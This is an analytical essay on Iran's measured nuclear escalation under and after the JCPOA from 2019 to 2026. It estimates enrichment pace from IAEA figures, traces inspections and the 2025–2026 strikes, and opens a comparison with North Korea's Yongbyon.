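Rouhani announced on 8 May 2019 that Iran would no longer observe the caps on enriched uranium and heavy water. He gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore Iran's oil sales and banking links. Dina Esfandiary, writing for Good Authority, traced the deadline to the JCPOA's dispute procedure, which could bring back United Nations sanctions after 65 days, leaving Iran five days to decide whether to carry out its threats. She expected the enriched uranium stock to take several months to reach its cap, but it took less than two months. The stock grew by about 10 kilograms between the IAEA's February report and 20 May, then by another 31 in the next six weeks. On 1 July the IAEA measured 205.0 kilograms, about 1 percent over the limit. The heavy water stock did not pass its limit of 130 tonnes until November.

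Iran took its second step when the 60 days ran out. On 7 July it told the IAEA that Natanz would enrich uranium to as much as 5 percent, and the next day the agency's monitors confirmed that enrichment had passed the deal's 3.67 percent limit. Iran put the level at about 4.5 percent. It had given two months' notice of this breach, and its demand had not changed. A foreign ministry spokesman called the steps "reversible" and urged Europe to speed up its efforts to save the deal, according to Sputnik News' *Iran's FM Confirms Tehran Has Breached Nuclear Deal* (2019). By 19 August only 25.1 of Iran's 241.6 kilograms of enriched uranium were at the higher level, and Iran was still using 5,060 centrifuges.

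Iran did not carry out two other threats. Rouhani had said in May that Iran might resume construction of the Arak reactor, whose original design would have produced substantial amounts of plutonium, but inspectors still saw no such work in February 2020. Mairson reported that Iran's atomic energy organisation said in July it would consider enriching to 20 percent after another 60 days. When the 60 days ended, Iran took a less conspicuous step instead.

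The third step got less attention than the others but went further technically. On 5 September Rouhani said all limits on nuclear research would be gone by the next day. Two days later inspectors found 56 advanced centrifuges installed or being installed at the pilot plant at Natanz, although none was running with uranium yet, according to the IAEA's *September 2019 Board Report* (2019). The JCPOA required Iran to mix the enriched and depleted uranium from its research machines back together, so it kept no enriched uranium from its tests. Iran now changed the pipes to keep the two apart. By 25 September the smaller research cascades were collecting enriched uranium or were ready to, and Iran had told the IAEA that it would add larger ones. Inspectors also found Iran making centrifuge rotors from carbon fibre that was not under continuous surveillance.

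Iran justified the third step by complaining that Europe had not kept its promises. An Iranian official told the IAEA's acting head that the deal "is no one-way street", according to Press TV (2019), Iran's state broadcaster. Brewer and Tabatabai called the research "the one outlier" in an otherwise gradual pattern, because over time it could shorten the time Iran would need to deploy better machines on a large scale.

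Iran's fourth step was to restart enrichment at Fordow in November 2019, when it renewed its demand for oil and metal exports and working banks. It began enriching with two cascades on 9 November, then added two more on 25 November and the last two on 22 January 2020, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020). The JCPOA had reserved the last pair for making stable isotopes, which have medical and industrial uses. All 1,044 centrifuges were now enriching uranium, 50% more than the 696 Iran had assigned to the task in November. The step was therefore larger than what Iran had announced on the first day.

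Iran took its fifth step on 5 January 2020, two days after an American drone strike killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who commanded its operations abroad. The cabinet said that Iran would no longer observe any operational limits, including the limit on the number of centrifuges, and that "technical needs" would govern the programme. Diplomats had expected a step around that date because of the 60-day cycle. Iran called this step its last and offered to return to compliance if the United States lifted its sanctions.

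Two months later the IAEA reported no change in Iran's conduct in connection with that announcement. Natanz still had 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, known as IR-1s, and the agency still had the same access. In CSIS's *Iran's Recent Nuclear Announcement in the Context of Rising Regional Tensions*, Eric Brewer had already noted that Iran tended to announce bold steps and carry them out slowly. That description fits the centrifuge limit at Natanz, but it fits Fordow less well, because Iran started the final two cascades there 17 days after the announcement.

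### How fast was Iran going?

IAEA figures allow an estimate of the pace ratio (output divided by the technical maximum) for the 108 days from 3 November 2019 to 19 February 2020. Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew by 648.6 kilograms in that time, to 1,020.9 kilograms. Up to 268.5 kilograms of the increase came from the research machines and was enriched to no more than 2 percent. The other 380.1 kilograms were enriched to no more than 4.5 percent.

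Converting this to separative work requires an assumption about how much uranium-235 Iran left behind in its waste. By February 2015 Natanz had used 156,734 kilograms of gas to make 13,730 kilograms of product, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2015). That is wasteful, but it means that each kilogram of product took less work than in Holdren's calculations. At the same rate of waste, a kilogram at 4.5 percent takes about 5 SWU and a kilogram at 2 percent about 1.3. Iran therefore did roughly

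(380.1 × 5) + (268.5 × 1.3) ≈ 2,250 SWU.

For the maximum, the natural starting point is the equipment Iran had before the deal. In February 2015 it had 15,420 IR-1s at Natanz and 2,710 at Fordow, or 18,130 in all. If each could do 1 SWU a year, then in 108 days they could have done

18,130 × 108/365 ≈ 5,364 SWU,

and the pace ratio is 2,250 ÷ 5,364, or 0.42. With Heinonen's lower estimate of 0.75 SWU per machine, it is 0.56. The same method gives much lower ratios for the months before. The stock figures for August and early November appear in Associated Press' *Atomic watchdog* (2019), and the calculation treats everything Iran made before November as 4.5 percent material, which slightly exaggerates the work.

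| Period | Growth in stock | Growth per 30 days | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July to 19 August 2019 | 36.6 kg | 22 kg | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| 19 August to 3 November 2019 | 130.7 kg | 52 kg | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| 3 November 2019 to 19 February 2020 | 648.6 kg | 180 kg | 0.42 to 0.56 |

The summer figure is good evidence of restraint. Iran was doing only about a third of the work that even its 5,060 permitted machines could do, and the winter rise makes it unlikely that those machines were simply broken. Most of that rise must have come from working the Natanz machines harder and from the research cascades, which by February included two with 164 advanced machines each. The Nation Thailand's *U.N. agency sees sharp increase in Iran's uranium stockpile* attributed most of it to about 1,000 centrifuges that Iran had returned to production at Fordow, but these made up only a sixth of the IR-1s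 in use by February, and a third of the Fordow machines had been enriching for just four weeks.

The winter figure is harder to interpret because it depends on whether the stored centrifuges would have worked. In early 2015 Iran was feeding uranium to only 54 of its 90 IR-1 cascades at Natanz, and 12 of the 16 cascades at Fordow had never received any. If Iran could have brought back only the 9,850 or so machines that were running then, the ratio would rise to at least 0.77, which would mean Iran was not holding back much. But the calculation also leaves out 1,008 IR-2m centrifuges, a more advanced model that Iran had installed at Natanz but never fed with uranium. If they had worked and each had done the work of four IR-1s, the ratio would fall to about 0.34.

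In September 2020, according to Crisis Group, a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation said that the country was making 250 to 300 kilograms of enriched uranium a month, as much as before the deal. By weight, he was about right. The winter growth of 180 kilograms of uranium a month corresponds to about 266 kilograms of gas. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2015), total production at Natanz had reached 14,411 kilograms by 12 May 2015, which was 681 more than in early February, or about 217 kilograms a month. Comparing by weight makes the later output look better than it was, because so much of the winter's product was barely enriched. Still, it is misleading to call Iran's production from the end of 2019 slow without adding that this is relative to what it could have produced with all its centrifuges.

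After that winter the rate levelled off. The stock grew by 550 kilograms in the next quarter and 533 in the one after. In *Iran's Nuclear Program Remains on Steady Trajectory*, the Arms Control Association took this as a sign that Iran was not rushing to build a bomb. The machines in use may have reached their limit, but Iran was still choosing not to add many more.

### What Iran could have done

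Carmi's article is a useful check because he wrote it before Iran took its first step. He listed six moves that Iran might make or threaten. By February 2020 it had made two of them, accumulating nuclear material beyond the limits and speeding up research on advanced centrifuges. It had not made the other four: resuming enrichment on its former scale, enriching to 20 percent, no longer applying the Additional Protocol (an agreement that gives inspectors wider access) and making new IR-1 centrifuges.

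Iran's quickest way to expand enrichment would have been to take its old centrifuges out of storage. When the JCPOA took effect, Iran had moved its surplus machines from Natanz's production hall to another hall at the same site, as the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed. According to a January 2020 Brookings analysis, Iran could reinstall thousands of them fairly fast and shorten its breakout time significantly. In the quarter that ended in February 2020, Iran took 92 IR-1 centrifuges out of storage for Natanz, all to replace failed machines.

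Enriching to 20 percent would have been more alarming, and a year later Iran showed how easily it could do so. After parliament passed a law requiring it, Iran told the IAEA on 31 December 2020 that it planned to produce 20 percent uranium at Fordow, according to the IAEA's *Iran Begins Enriching Uranium to 20 Percent at Fordow* (2021). Enrichment began on 4 January. A government spokesman said the president had given the order "in the last few days", Iran International reported. The atomic energy organisation's spokesman said the job had taken 12 hours, according to IRNA's *20% Uranium Enrichment Started in Fordow Facility* (2021).

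The 12 hours are the organisation's own figure and may cover only the last stage. Technicians also had to link the six cascades in pairs, and the JCPOA had required Iran to remove the pipework for such links. But the notice, the order and the start all came within about a week. Iran used 1,044 centrifuges at Fordow, the same number it had been running there since 22 January 2020. It also already knew the technique, having made 447.8 kilograms of 20 percent gas before it stopped in January 2014. So for most of 2020, a lack of equipment or skill cannot explain why Iran stayed at 4.5 percent.

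The argument is weaker for July 2019, when Iran had little uranium. Iran had once used 1,630.8 kilograms of gas enriched to up to 5 percent to make 201.9 kilograms at 20 percent at its pilot plant, a ratio of about eight to one. At that ratio, the 184 kilograms of uranium it held as gas on 1 July 2019 would have yielded only about 23 kilograms at 20 percent, well short of what it needed for a bomb. Enriching to 20 percent that summer would have frightened other governments without bringing Iran much closer to a weapon, so its restraint is better evidence about its diplomacy than about its military plans.

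Iran had also restricted inspections before, when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2006, two days after the IAEA referred it to the UN Security Council. In 2019 and early 2020 it continued to apply the protocol, gave inspectors daily access to both enrichment plants when they asked and left the electronic monitors running. The exceptions included carbon fibre that was outside surveillance, the detention of an IAEA inspector in the autumn and unexplained uranium particles at an undeclared site. Even so, Iran did not cut off inspections and monitoring, which a state preparing to race for a bomb would have had good reason to do first.

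### Why it held back

Iran's hope of trade with Europe best explains its restraint in the first year and its 60-day deadlines. Ian Stewart, a nonproliferation researcher at King's College London, added that Iran would lose European support if it escalated too far. In *Iran eases nuclear restrictions; an environment for miscalculation and escalation*, Stewart (2019) also pointed to domestic politics, since limited steps let Rouhani and Zarif show that they were responding without leaving the deal. By the winter, though, Iran was making less effort to give Europe time. It gave a day's notice at Fordow, and it started the last two cascades there eight days after Britain, France and Germany began the procedure that could restore UN sanctions. Russia and China may have mattered more by then. The Brookings analysis argued that Iran could also lose their support if it expanded its nuclear program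 aggressively.

Iran may also have been waiting for the American election of November 2020, since many Democratic candidates had promised to rejoin the deal. Brewer and Tabatabai calculated in December 2019 that the 60-day cycle gave Iran six more chances to escalate before the vote, and they thought it might need to go further to keep up the pressure. Iran used one of the six and then announced that it would take no more steps. This is consistent with Iran wanting to keep the deal alive until it knew who would be president. The election can't explain Iran's restraint in 2018 and early 2019, when the vote was still far off.

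Iran may have left its IR-1s in storage because they were outdated, which is a better technical explanation than that they were broken. According to the Brookings analysis, Iran's engineers had planned to spend the JCPOA years developing better centrifuges and then install those. Putting thousands of IR-1s back made little technical or economic sense, and choosing a successor could take several more years. If so, counting the stored IR-1s overstates how much Iran gave up, and the true pace ratio was higher than 0.42. But this doesn't explain why Iran underused the 5,060 machines already running in the summer of 2019, or why it kept enrichment to 4.5 percent.

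Fear of attack probably mattered too. According to the Brookings analysis, the risk of an American or Israeli strike was perhaps the more decisive consideration. After Soleimani's death Iran had a motive and a pretext to do something drastic, and Brewer listed enriching to 20 percent or leaving the deal altogether among the possibilities. Iran kept to its schedule instead, which might well have been due to fear or to hope that sanctions would still be lifted. But fear alone doesn't explain why Iran kept publicising its steps and saying what it wanted in return for stopping.

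### Attacks on ships and oil

Iran showed much less restraint outside its nuclear program. On 12 May 2019, four days after Rouhani's first announcement, mines damaged four oil tankers off Fujairah in the United Arab Emirates. Attackers damaged two more tankers in the Gulf of Oman on 13 June. The United States blamed Iran for both incidents. Iran acknowledged shooting down an American surveillance drone on 20 June, and in July it seized a British tanker. On 14 September, drones and cruise missiles badly damaged the Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais. The United States, Saudi Arabia and the three European parties to the JCPOA all attributed the attack to Iran. According to Crisis Group, Washington came close to a military clash with Iran twice, after the drone was shot down and after the Abqaiq attack.

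These attacks make it harder to believe that Iran went slowly at Natanz because it feared war in general. It may have thought that deniable attacks in the Gulf were less likely to provoke airstrikes than a sudden move towards weapons-grade uranium. Brewer and Tabatabai saw the attacks and the nuclear steps as complementary ways to press the United States over its sanctions. A few weeks later, Brewer read the modest fifth step as a sign that Iran wanted to keep nuclear and regional matters apart. Iran could have done both, using force in the Gulf to add pressure while keeping the nuclear programme out of the cycle of retaliation.

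They also make it hard to isolate the effect of the nuclear steps. A European government that felt new urgency in the summer of 2019 could have been responding to the tanker incidents as much as to a few dozen kilograms of uranium.

### Bargaining, extortion or progress towards a bomb?

Most of the analysts who called the steps calibrated also thought that Iran was seeking relief from sanctions. Critics who called the steps extortion saw a similar purpose. Carmi expected Iran to "blackmail" the other parties into economic concessions, and in January 2021 the US State Department called the enrichment to 20 percent "nuclear extortion", according to a report carried by SpaceWar. Both groups described a threat, a demand and an offer to stop. They disagreed over whether Iran was entitled to do this after the United States had broken the bargain first, and whether anyone should make concessions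 in return.

By March 2020 there was stronger evidence than a few months earlier for a different claim, that Iran was steadily approaching a bomb. David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, said Iran's stock of enriched uranium had reached "levels not expected just a few weeks ago". He estimated that Iran's breakout time had fallen to about three and a half months. In January, Brewer had written that it was still much closer to a year than to the two or three months it had been before the deal. The estimates differ partly because the latest IAEA stock figure available to Brewer was 372.3 kilograms, from early November. Brewer and Tabatabai's description of gradual accumulation was accurate when they wrote it, but Iran was already producing enriched uranium much faster.

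Iran's decisions to keep enriching uranium to only 4.5 percent and to let the inspectors stay suggest that it was not rushing to build a bomb in that period, though it could still have been planning to develop the ability to build one later. Its shorter breakout time doesn't show what it intended. The sanctions also stayed in place during those months, so there was no test of whether Iran would reverse its steps if they were lifted.

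## Did measured steps protect Iran from attack?

Measured steps did not protect Iran permanently. Israel bombed its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the United States joined in nine days later, and both countries attacked again on 28 February 2026. But Iran had first exceeded a JCPOA limit almost six years before the June 2025 attack, and in that time it raised enrichment from 3.67 percent to 60 percent without an open attack on its enrichment plants. It is hard to say how much its method delayed an attack, because after 2020 Iran took larger steps, gave less notice of them and often took them in retaliation.

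### A law with deadlines

On 27 November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had led Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. Iran blamed Israel. Within a week its parliament passed a law ordering the government to produce at least 120 kilograms of 20 percent uranium a year and to install 1,000 advanced IR-2m centrifuges within three months. The government also had to end all inspections beyond basic safeguards if Iran did not receive sanctions relief within two months. Officials who disobeyed faced punishment. Rouhani opposed the law and said it would harm diplomacy.

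Until then his government had chosen when to take each step and could hold one back, as it did in September 2019 with its threat to enrich to 20 percent. The law removed part of that choice. By Schelling's logic, this should have made Iran's threats more believable, since nobody can talk a negotiator out of a date that parliament has set. But it also weakened Iran's promises, because the government now had to take a proposal to parliament before it could reverse course. The date for restricting inspections, 23 February 2021, came only five weeks after Joe Biden took office, which left very little time to negotiate the return to the deal that he had promised.

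Rouhani's officials kept some room to negotiate. Two days before the deadline, they agreed with the IAEA that certain cameras would keep recording for three months, and that Iran would hand over the recordings if the United States lifted its sanctions. The agreement angered members of parliament, who voted to refer Rouhani to the judiciary.

Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure what they produced. But they lost regular access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, and the IAEA says it has been unable to verify Iran's centrifuge inventory since that month. Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol and stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities. From then on, outsiders knew Iran's output fairly well but had to guess how many spare centrifuges it had, which made estimates of its technical maximum pace less reliable.

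### From 20 to 60 percent

By mid-February 2021 Iran held 17.6 kilograms of the 20 percent enriched uranium that the law required. On 11 April, five days after talks on restoring the JCPOA opened in Vienna, an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel again. Two days later, in response, it announced that it would enrich to 60 percent, which the law had not required, and it began within the week.

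The later steps mostly followed votes by the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors.

| Date | What came first | What Iran did | Notice and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Assassination and new law | Enriched to 20 percent at Fordow | Four days' notice; no extra centrifuges |
| April 2021 | Sabotage at Natanz | Enriched to 60 percent at the pilot plant | A few days' notice; small amounts |
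| June 2022 | Board censure | Removed 27 monitoring cameras | Almost no notice; plant inspections continued |
| November 2022 | Board censure | Enriched to 60 percent at Fordow too | Announced as it began; two cascades |
| January 2023 | No public trigger | Changed the links between cascades at Fordow | No notice; inspectors discovered it |
| December 2024 | Board censure | Raised 60 percent output at Fordow about sevenfold | Told the IAEA; few limits |
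| June 2025 | Board finding of non-compliance | Declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared the same day; inspectors never saw it |

Iran still announced most of these steps, and until late 2024 most were limited in scale, but they largely stopped coming with a demand. In 2019 the Europeans knew what Iran wanted them to do before the next deadline. After a censure vote, they had nothing to reverse, so Iran was punishing them for that vote and perhaps hoping to deter the next.

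The January 2023 episode fits the pattern of measured steps least well. On an unannounced visit to Fordow, inspectors found that Iran had connected two cascades in a way it had not declared, and samples from the plant contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent. Iran said the particles resulted from an unintended fluctuation. Inspectors found no stock at that level, but making such changes without declaring them does not help a state get credit for restraint.

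### The acceleration of late 2024

The IAEA's quarterly figures show how Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 percent grew. About 42 kilograms of it is enough for one bomb if enriched further.

| Date | Stock | Growth per 30 days since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2021 | 2.4 kg | |
| 6 November 2021 | 17.7 kg | 2.7 kg |
| 22 October 2022 | 62.3 kg | 3.8 kg |
| 13 May 2023 | 114.1 kg | 7.7 kg |
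| 26 October 2024 | 182.3 kg | 3.8 kg |
| 8 February 2025 | 274.8 kg | 26.4 kg |
| 17 May 2025 | 408.6 kg | 41.0 kg |
| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 kg | 35.9 kg |

The slower growth between May 2023 and October 2024 partly reflects a temporary cut in production, but oversight was getting worse during the same period. In June 2024 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, complained that Iran still had not reversed its decision to bar several inspectors, according to UN News' *Iran’s uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024). By November, the amount of weapons-grade uranium Iran could produce had risen again, according to Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024).

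During a visit by Grossi that month, Iran made an offer that resembled its earlier bargaining. It proposed to stop adding to its 60 percent stock at around 185 kilograms and began preparing to do so. Diplomats understood that the offer depended on the board not censuring Iran again. The Western governments pressed ahead, and the board passed their resolution on 21 November. In their view, a cap at 185 kilograms would have left Iran with enough material for four bombs.

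Two weeks later Iran told the IAEA that it would start making 60 percent uranium at Fordow from gas enriched to 20 percent instead of 5 percent. Fordow alone would then produce over 34 kilograms a month. If the waste contains 2 percent uranium-235 with the poorer feed and 5 percent with the richer one, a kilogram at 60 percent takes about 17 SWU to make from 5 percent gas but only about 4 SWU from 20 percent gas. A pace ratio based on enrichment work would therefore leave out most of the acceleration.

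Iran had held hundreds of kilograms at 20 percent for about two years, so it could have done this much earlier. That is good evidence that it had been holding back until December 2024. The new pace also could not have lasted unless Iran made more 20 percent material. The stock fell from 839.2 kilograms in late October to 184.1 kilograms on 13 June 2025, and at the rate of the last few months it would have run out in under two months.

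### June 2025

*Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) reports that the November resolution had also asked the IAEA for a full account of Iran's undeclared nuclear work. The agency delivered it on 31 May 2025. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* describes the account as containing clear evidence of past violations but none of a current illicit programme. On 12 June the board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Iran responded the same day by declaring a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to see it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that day.

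The United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and Israel's attacks lasted until 24 June. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons. He also cited Iran's plans to mass-produce ballistic missiles. President Trump said the United States aimed to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity. He had set a 60-day deadline for a deal that spring, and he pointed out that Israel attacked on day 61. American and Iranian negotiators had planned to meet again two days after the attack.

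### Sanctions return, and a second war

Iran first responded by restricting inspectors. On 2 July its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Britain, France and Germany could restore the UN sanctions that the JCPOA had lifted. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that they offered to delay this if Iran let inspectors in and held talks on its enriched uranium, among other things. On 9 September Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement with Grossi in Cairo on how inspections could resume. The Europeans did not think this was enough, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

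Iran then withdrew from the Cairo agreement in stages. It announced that it would suspend the agreement but remain in the NPT, according to Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. After another board resolution on 20 November, it formally ended the agreement. This looks like the old method applied to inspections, but Iran was giving up very little. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* noted that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement.

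Early in 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. On 6 February the IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February to advise on verification. A day later, inspectors reported unexplained activity at bombed enrichment sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026).

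The United States and Israel attacked the next day. Trump named Iran's missiles, navy and nuclear programme as targets and urged Iranians to take over their government. The attacks damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and severely damaged a heavy water plant. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April, and on 17 June Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum meant to end the war. Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out the memorandum's nuclear terms. Iran would, at a minimum, dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, and the United States would end all its sanctions. The two governments left the future of enrichment to a final deal, which they hoped to reach within 60 days.

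Fighting resumed within two weeks. The memorandum's 60-day deadline passed in August without a deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires*. In early September the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran hit American targets in Jordan, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

### What remains

The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not said what became of its highly enriched uranium, and that inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, 440.9 kilograms, is therefore almost a year and a half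 old.

Grossi thought in late 2025 that all of this material was still at the bombed sites, according to INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute. He had seen no satellite evidence of renewed enrichment. Iranian officials also said enrichment had stopped because of the damage. But inspectors cannot confirm any of this, and the war did not add to what they knew. The IAEA's reports of June 2026 differed very little from those issued just before the fighting, as The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* observed.

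Two sites worry outsiders most. The IAEA still does not know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. Iran has also been working on a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, which the Institute for Science and International Security considers a possible site for rebuilding the centrifuge programme.

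### Access and treaty withdrawal as leverage

There is no public evidence that Iran is using enrichment to bargain again. It is clearly bargaining with inspections, though its terms keep changing. On 24 June 2026 Grossi said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), while an Iranian diplomat said that they would come only after a final deal (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, *Iranian diplomat says nuclear site inspections will only come after final deal*, 2026). In August Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, demanded an agreed procedure for inspecting sites in wartime (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). In late November he ruled out inspections under threat of attack, or while the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes (Press TV, *Iran's nuclear chief*, 2026).

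This is a weak form of compellence, because the other side can't be sure that meeting one demand will be enough. Bargaining also may not be Iran's main purpose. Iran told the IAEA in February that normal inspections would conflict with its "essential security considerations", and a government that expects more bombing has good reason to keep the location of its uranium secret. At the November board meeting, Iran's ambassador said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Still, Iran agreed in June to dilute the uranium in return for an end to sanctions, which suggests that it was willing to trade the stock on some terms.

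The threat to leave the NPT is closer to what Iran did in 2019. A state must give three months' notice before leaving, which gives others a deadline and the state time to change its mind. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, lawmakers put forward a withdrawal bill in March 2026, but parliament was not meeting in person because of the war, and the Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, could still have vetoed it.

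On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026). FDD expected China and Russia to oppose new penalties. Britain, France, Germany and the United States argued in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the board had already waited more than a year to give Iran a chance to cooperate. Within two weeks Iranian lawmakers had submitted an NPT withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026).

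In November the head of parliament's national security committee said that parliament would quickly pass such a law once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). The leaders had not decided to leave. Keeping the bills ready gives Iran some pressure without the danger of using them. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, told DW that other countries would almost certainly take withdrawal as a signal about Iran's intentions.

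### Did the slow pace buy time?

The best evidence that measured steps protected Iran comes from the Biden years. A US spokesperson quoted by the International Crisis Group said that "all of these steps are reversible and the path for diplomacy remains open", which is what a state using calibrated noncompliance wants others to conclude. In October 2024, after Iran had fired about 180 missiles at Israel, Biden said publicly that he would not support a strike on Iran's nuclear sites. Later that month Israel bombed air defences and missile factories but left the enrichment plants alone, even though it had a pretext and aircraft over Iran, and Iran already had enough 60 percent enriched uranium for four bombs.

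The timing also fits the view that measured steps protected Iran. No one openly attacked its enrichment plants while its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew by a few kilograms a month, and Israel attacked six months after Iran sped up production.

Israel and the United States also had other reasons not to attack. Israel had reason to fear rockets from Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and it lacked bombs heavy enough to be confident of destroying Fordow. Biden did not want another war in the Middle East, regardless of Iran's enrichment. We also can't know what would have happened if Iran had moved as fast as it could in 2021. Going slowly did not protect Iran from sabotage, which set back its work at Natanz and gave it a reason to take a larger step. The slow pace probably helped delay an attack, mainly by giving Biden, who already preferred diplomacy, a reason to wait.

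### Did small steps add up to too much?

Powell and Chadefaux would expect a state to fight when its rival is about to become much stronger. No single step before December 2024 came close to making Iran that much stronger, but the steps together did. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in May 2025 that Iran would probably need less than a week to make enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb. Heinonen had thought inspectors would take about two weeks to catch even an unconcealed violation. If both estimates were right, Iran could have finished enriching the uranium before inspectors caught it, and other governments would have had to rely on catching it while it built the weapon.

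The attackers' stated reasons and the return of UN sanctions both support this explanation. Netanyahu cited the number of bombs Iran could make, and Trump cited its enrichment capacity. France's representative told the Security Council in 2025 that Iran had exceeded every JCPOA limit and that "the escalation is continuing", according to the United Nations. The European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS, later said that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent had no credible civilian justification.

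Iran's growing uranium stockpile does not explain the date of Israel's attack so well. Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for one bomb by May 2022, and nobody attacked for three more years. If Israel had a limit, it was higher than one bomb's worth. The rapid growth from four bombs' worth to ten may have mattered more, and that was no longer a series of small steps. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Netanyahu disagreed, but he did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to check his claim.

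### Would the attacks have come anyway?

Netanyahu said he ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024, soon after Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah. He expected Iran to rush for a bomb once its allies could no longer protect it. If his account is accurate, Israel was planning the attack before Iran sped up production at Fordow, so the acceleration can't have been the original reason, though it may have helped persuade Trump. By then an attack had become less dangerous for Israel, regardless of how fast Iran enriched uranium, because Hezbollah was much weaker and Israel had destroyed important Iranian air defences.

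Some of the complaints against Iran also had nothing to do with pace. The board's finding of June 2025 concerned nuclear material and activities at places Iran had never declared. In talks that spring, the United States came to demand that Iran stop enriching altogether, which ruled out even a very slow programme. Iran's missiles were another complaint.

The 2026 war is the clearest evidence that a slow pace was not enough to protect Iran. The United States and Israel attacked even though, as far as anyone outside Iran could tell, enrichment had stopped eight months earlier. Their aims by then went well beyond the nuclear programme. In November, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) judged that the risk of another full-scale attack had fallen for the time being because of the US midterm results.

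But Iran's earlier steps still mattered in 2026, because they had produced the missing 440.9 kilograms of uranium. Debs and Monteiro's argument that states may attack on suspicion alone fits this period better than any earlier one. The IAEA had told Iran in January that, without declarations and access, it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Iran could have reduced that suspicion by showing inspectors the uranium or diluting it under their supervision. It agreed to dilution only in June, after more than three months of war.

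## Did North Korea hold back when it reopened Yongbyon?

North Korea did not hold back much. In the winter of 2002–03 it restarted its small reactor about as fast as it had told inspectors it would. By its own account, it also reprocessed its 8,000 stored fuel rods at the plant's normal working rate. When the next agreement collapsed in 2009, it reprocessed more fuel within months but left the reactor idle for four years, mostly for reasons unrelated to bargaining. It still tried to use Yongbyon as leverage by offering to refreeze the site if the United States met its demands.

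### From the oil cutoff to the treaty withdrawal

On 14 November 2002 the consortium that supplied North Korea with fuel oil decided to suspend deliveries. The last shipment, already at sea, arrived five days later. North Korea's first responses were mild. Its foreign ministry called the suspension a "wanton violation" of the Agreed Framework, and the government reportedly barred the officials who checked where the oil went, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *North Korea Turns Its Back on NPT in Spiralling Diplomatic Confrontation* (2003).

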